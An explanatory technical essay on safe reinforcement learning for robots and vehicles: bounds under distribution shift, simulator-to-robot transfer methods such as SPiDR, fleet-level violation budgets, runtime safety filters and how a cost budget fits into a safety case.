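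A robot would come close to this worst case only if its first unlucky transition took it from perfect safety to permanent violation. Most unlucky transitions are harmless, and a robot can recover from many of the others. If no change of state can raise the expected number of later violating steps by more than 20, the bound falls to about e × T × 20, or 2 steps in this example. A designer can therefore make a policy less sensitive to shift by making recovery quick, for instance with a controller that backs the robot out of any hazard it enters.

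Noisy sensors have a similar effect. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an adversary that slightly alters what an agent observes at each step. They bound the loss of discounted reward by the average change in the agent's action probabilities, again measured in total variation, times

2 × (largest reward per step) / (1 − γ)²

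This multiplier is 20,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1. The term 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the episode length, so the bound again grows with the square of that length. Andam and colleagues study rewards rather than cost budgets, but discounted costs add up in the same way.

Total variation is a poor measure for many physical changes, though. If a robot's motion has no randomness and the floor is slightly more slippery than in training, every step ends in a slightly different place. The total variation between two certain but different outcomes is 1, the maximum, even if they are a fraction of a millimetre apart, so the bound is useless in this case.

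As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the Wasserstein distance instead, which takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. Their bound on the discounted cost in the real world is

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γ/(1 − γ)] × L × average distance

where L is the most that future cost can change per unit of change in the state. With γ = 0.99, the factor in square brackets is 99. If moving the robot by a metre changes its future cost by at most 10, an average prediction error of 1 millimetre adds up to 0.99. On the discounted scale, 25 violating steps spread over an episode come to about 2.5, so an error of a millimetre could use up 40% of the budget.

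The bound fits graded costs better than hazard indicators. An indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard circle, so an arbitrarily small movement there can change the cost by 1, and no finite L can bound the change in cost per unit of distance moved.

### From the simulator to the robot

In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected developers to move towards training in the real world because people and complex systems are hard to simulate. By contrast, As and colleagues studied agents that train only in a simulator and then have to be safe on their first real run, an arrangement that remains common in robotics.

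The usual way to prepare a policy for deployment is domain randomisation, which trains it in many versions of the simulator with different friction, mass and so on. The policy then has to meet the budget on average over the versions. Suppose it has an expected 10 violating steps per episode in nine versions and 160 in a tenth. The average is 25, so the policy meets the budget. But the real robot has only one set of physical properties, and if they resemble those of the tenth version, the policy's expected cost is more than six times the budget. The simulator may also be wrong in ways that none of its versions cover.

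As and colleagues tested this on a fast remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They ran each policy on the real machine without further training, five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. For both machines, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. Repeating the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm gave a similar result.

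Their remedy, SPiDR, makes the agent pay for uncertainty:

1. At each step of training, several versions of the simulator predict the next state.
2. The algorithm measures how much the predictions vary.
3. It multiplies this variance by a coefficient and adds the result to the cost of the step.
4. The agent trains on the increased cost, with the original budget.

An agent trained with SPiDR tends to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome depends heavily on the unknown physics. On the Go1, the predictions disagreed most when the robot was stumbling or flipping over. SPiDR policies stayed within the limit on both the Go1 and the race car. On the race car they also did the task better, because the ordinary policies drove fast and overshot the target.

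In further tests, As and colleagues trained in one simulator and tested in an altered one. Policies trained without randomisation and those trained with ordinary randomisation exceeded the limit on all six tasks, while SPiDR stayed within it on all six. Eight simulator versions per step were enough in the three tasks where they varied the number, and even 32 slowed training only slightly.

SPiDR's theorem guarantees safety in the real world only if the added cost is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error. Measuring that error takes data from the real system, which the method is meant to do without. Disagreement between versions of the simulator is a reasonable substitute if reality is close to one of them. But if every version omits the same thing, such as a loose cable under the robot's foot, they can agree and all be wrong. Five or ten trials are enough to expose a large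 violation, but sampling error makes them too few to confirm compliance close to the limit.

Robust constrained reinforcement learning requires the policy to meet the budget in the worst version of the physics within a stated range, not only on average. Vignola and colleagues similarly required it for every sampled version. Training is harder because the version that is worst for cost may not be the one that is worst for reward. As and colleagues compared SPiDR with RAMU, a practical robust algorithm without a formal guarantee. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on one group of simulated tasks. But on the real Go1, a RAMU policy trained with the default settings followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the others, while the SPiDR policies completed every trial.

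Medicine has a similar problem when a new patient responds differently from those in the training data. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated patients across three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that met their constraints in training often broke safety requirements on patients they had not trained with. The study then added a shield, which uses a learned model of the patient to block actions it predicts to be unsafe. For PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two of the stronger algorithms, this raised the time that blood glucose spent in the target range by 13–14%.

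### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, moved policies from simulators to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. They trained the policies under a chance constraint with a limit of zero, meaning that at most 10% of the humanoid's ten-second episodes and 5% of the drone's could contain any violation.

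In the humanoid's walking task, a violation meant that the body dropped below 0.67 m, leaned too far, or had its centre of pressure outside the area supported by its feet. For the drone, it meant coming within 10 cm of an obstacle or the edge of the arena. Some of the obstacles moved towards the drone.

A cost of 1 for each episode with a violation expresses this requirement directly, but Mestres and colleagues found that it tended to stall learning, so they set a budget on violating steps instead. By Boole's inequality, if the expected number of violating steps per episode is at most 0.05, at most 5% of episodes can contain a violation. At 100 actions per second, the drone's episodes have 1,000 steps, the same as in Safety Gym, so its budget of 0.05 is 500 times stricter than a budget of 25.

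The actual cost function also gave the agent a small credit for staying well inside the safe region, and the algorithm discounted later costs. Discounting weakens the guarantee. By a formula in the paper, a discount factor of 0.999 over 500 steps raises the humanoid's 10% to about 13%. With a factor of 0.99, the formula allows a violation in every episode.

The RSGF-RL algorithm works out the policy change that PPO would make and estimates its effect on the constraint. It makes that change if it passes a safety condition, and otherwise makes the closest change that does. In simulation, agents trained with RSGF-RL had far fewer episodes with violations than agents trained with PPO alone, and their task rewards were usually similar. On the humanoid's squatting task, RSGF-RL was also safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, but the right penalty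 varied greatly between tasks.

The policies then ran on the real robots without retraining. The humanoid walked, crawled and squatted, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. Mestres and colleagues describe these runs and provide videos, but give no violation rates for the hardware in their account of the experiments. The runs show that policies trained under a strict budget can work on real machines, but not whether the 10% and 5% limits still held there.

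The theory also doesn't settle the question, because it concerns training. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet some of its assumptions, including those on the number of episodes per update and the size of each update. They relied on domain randomisation for the transfer, varying friction, disturbances and sensor errors for the humanoid, and drag, thrust and delays for the drone.

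### What compliance adds up to

Even if the average stays at 25 in deployment, the total number of violating steps grows with the number of episodes. If 1,000 robots each run 100 episodes a day, that is 100,000 episodes in total, and the fleet can have 2.5 million violating steps a day while staying within budget.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how often a violating step does real harm. Suppose one in a million injures someone. The fleet then injures 2.5 people a day, or more than 900 a year. If the operator could accept one injury a year, the budget would have to be about 0.027 violating steps per episode. A designer can do this calculation before training:

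budget = acceptable injuries per year / (episodes per year × injuries per violating step)

The same policy therefore needs a stricter budget when the fleet grows, although no robot has become more dangerous. The robots also all run the same network, so an unfamiliar situation that affects every site, such as the first snow of winter, can increase every robot's violations on the same day.

Engineers who certify safety equipment usually measure failure rates per hour. IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, limits this rate for functions that operate continuously. Its lowest integrity level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and its highest requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

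Converting a budget into such a rate takes three more numbers: the length of a step in seconds, the number of violating steps in a typical incident, and the share of incidents that are dangerous. The invented car specification from earlier includes the first two. At 20 steps per second, an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 50 seconds, and an hour of driving contains 72 episodes. A budget of 25 therefore allows 1,800 violating steps an hour. At 60 violating steps per collision, that is 30 collisions an hour. If every collision counts as a dangerous failure, this rate is three million times the loosest target in the standard.

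Mestres and colleagues set requirements that are far stricter than 25 steps but still much looser than such targets. An hour contains 360 ten-second periods, so a 10% limit allows violations in 36 of them and a 5% limit allows violations in 18. A humanoid can lean too far without hurting anyone, so these violations aren't dangerous failures in the standard's sense. But meeting the targets would still require showing that only a tiny fraction of them lead to harm.

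The lowest failure rates are hard to establish by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a machine has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, a developer needs about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous running. Engineers therefore also rely on arguments about the design, such as that two independent components must both fail before anyone is hurt.

### Counting violations outside the simulator

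To check a budget in deployment, an operator needs a way to count violating steps. In Safety Gym, the software can count them because it has the position of every object, including the hazard circles, which a bumper couldn't detect. The robot's default sensors are a simplified form of lidar that the software also computes from these positions, with a separate reading for each kind of object. A real laser scanner measures distances but doesn't identify objects as vases or gremlins.

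Some hazard indicators carry over easily to deployment. A contact sensor can detect collisions, and a thermometer can detect an overheated motor. Detecting that a robot is too close to a person requires a system that recognises people, and its errors affect the count of violating steps. If it detects 80% of them, a measured average of 20 means a true average of 25. The correction is harder when the robot navigates with the same camera, because the robot is more likely to hit a person the camera misses, and that violation is less likely to be counted. Using a separate sensor for the count partly avoids this problem.

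If violating steps can be usably counted, a large fleet can check its average quickly. Hoeffding's inequality requires 60,000 episodes for a margin of 5 violating steps. At 100 episodes a day per robot, one robot would take 600 days to complete them, while the fleet of 1,000 needs less than a day. Episodes in the same building aren't fully independent, so the number actually needed will be higher.

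A fleet-wide average can also hide a dangerous site. If 990 robots average 20 violating steps per episode and ten robots in one warehouse average 520, the fleet averages exactly 25. The operator should therefore track the average by site and by policy version, and decide in advance at what level to stop the robots. This monitoring limits how long a problem lasts, but it detects violations only after they have happened.

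### Turning the remaining budget into a limit on each action

A runtime filter tries to act earlier by checking every action before the robot carries it out. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes one that derives its limit from the budget. It works as follows:

1. Before each action, the filter subtracts the cost so far from the budget.
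2. It divides what remains by the number of steps left. The result is the largest cost the next action may have.
3. In dense or rapidly changing traffic, it lowers this limit further.
4. It estimates the cost of the action the policy has chosen. If that is within the limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a safer one.

If the cost estimates are correct and a safe enough alternative always exists, no action can use more than an equal share of the remaining budget, so the total cost never exceeds the budget. This holds in every episode, not just on average, regardless of what the policy does. If a change in the environment makes the policy choose unsafe actions more often, interventions become more frequent without increasing the cost.

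Under the formula, the basic limit can only stay the same or rise while the filter is working, because an action that costs no more than its equal share leaves at least as large a share for each later step. It falls only if an action turns out to cost more than the limit allowed. Tomashevskiy instead expects the filter to tighten as the budget runs down during an episode.

The rule also has an odd result for hazard indicators, leaving aside the adjustment for traffic. With a budget of 25 violating steps over 1,000 steps, the initial limit is 0.025. A violating step costs 1, so the filter blocks all violations until fewer than 25 steps remain. The limit then rises above 1, and the filter permits a violation on each of the last 24 steps. Like other limits on single steps, the filter suits graded costs better. For a 0-or-1 indicator, a designer would do better to forbid all predicted violations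 or use a shield like ProSh, which tracks expected future cost.

Tomashevskiy tested the filter in four simulated driving tasks: merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. Both the filtered and unfiltered runs used the same driving policy, trained with DQN, a standard algorithm. Each task had four levels of change in traffic density and behaviour. The filter reduced the average collision rate by 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The table averages the four tasks at each level.

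| Change in conditions | Collision rate without filter | Collision rate with filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0750 | 0.0015 |
| Mild | 0.0745 | 0.0035 |
| Average | 0.0976 | 0.0126 |
| High | 0.0816 | 0.0100 |

The filter helped at every level of change, but its collision rate was nearly seven times as high under the greatest change as under none. The experiment compared it only with an unfiltered policy. A filter with a fixed limit might have done as well, so the results don't show that linking the limit to the budget caused the improvement.

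The data also appears to contain errors. Many of the standard deviations for collision rate, risk from proximity and minimum distance are identical, although these quantities have different units. In the merging task, collision rates of 0.1231 and 0.1992 appear with minimum distances of 12.31 and 19.92. The 91.6% figure deserves little weight until someone reproduces the results.

Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the experiments were run only in simulation, with short training and few runs, and that the theory assumes a safe alternative is available. That assumption is the hardest to satisfy on a road. If a car is already too close and too fast, braking and swerving may both exceed the limit. A filter that checks only the next action can let the car reach that position through a series of individually acceptable steps.

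### The place of a budget in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A test showing that a policy meets its budget can support one claim in that argument.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does a met budget supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator counts the harms that matter | Hazard analysis, incident reports | No |
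| The permitted number of violations is tolerable | Data on severity and exposure | No, but it states the number to defend |
| The policy stays within that number under stated conditions | Fresh test episodes with the final policy | Yes |
| Deployment stays close to those conditions | Operating limits, tests of shift, monitoring | No |
| The system remains safe when conditions change | Tests of filters, emergency stops and human intervention | No |

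The third claim is useful because it specifies a policy, a hazard indicator, a set of conditions and a limit. A critic can therefore repeat the test or find a condition that it left out. The operator can also tell when the argument no longer applies, since a retrained policy, a new sensor or a site with unfamiliar layouts requires a new test.

For severe hazards, a developer may prefer to base the safety argument on a simple device that doesn't depend on the learned policy, such as a switch that cuts the motors when someone opens a gate. The budget can then limit how often the policy triggers the device. An operator can count these triggers without a simulator, and a rising count is an early warning that the policy is running in conditions it wasn't trained for.
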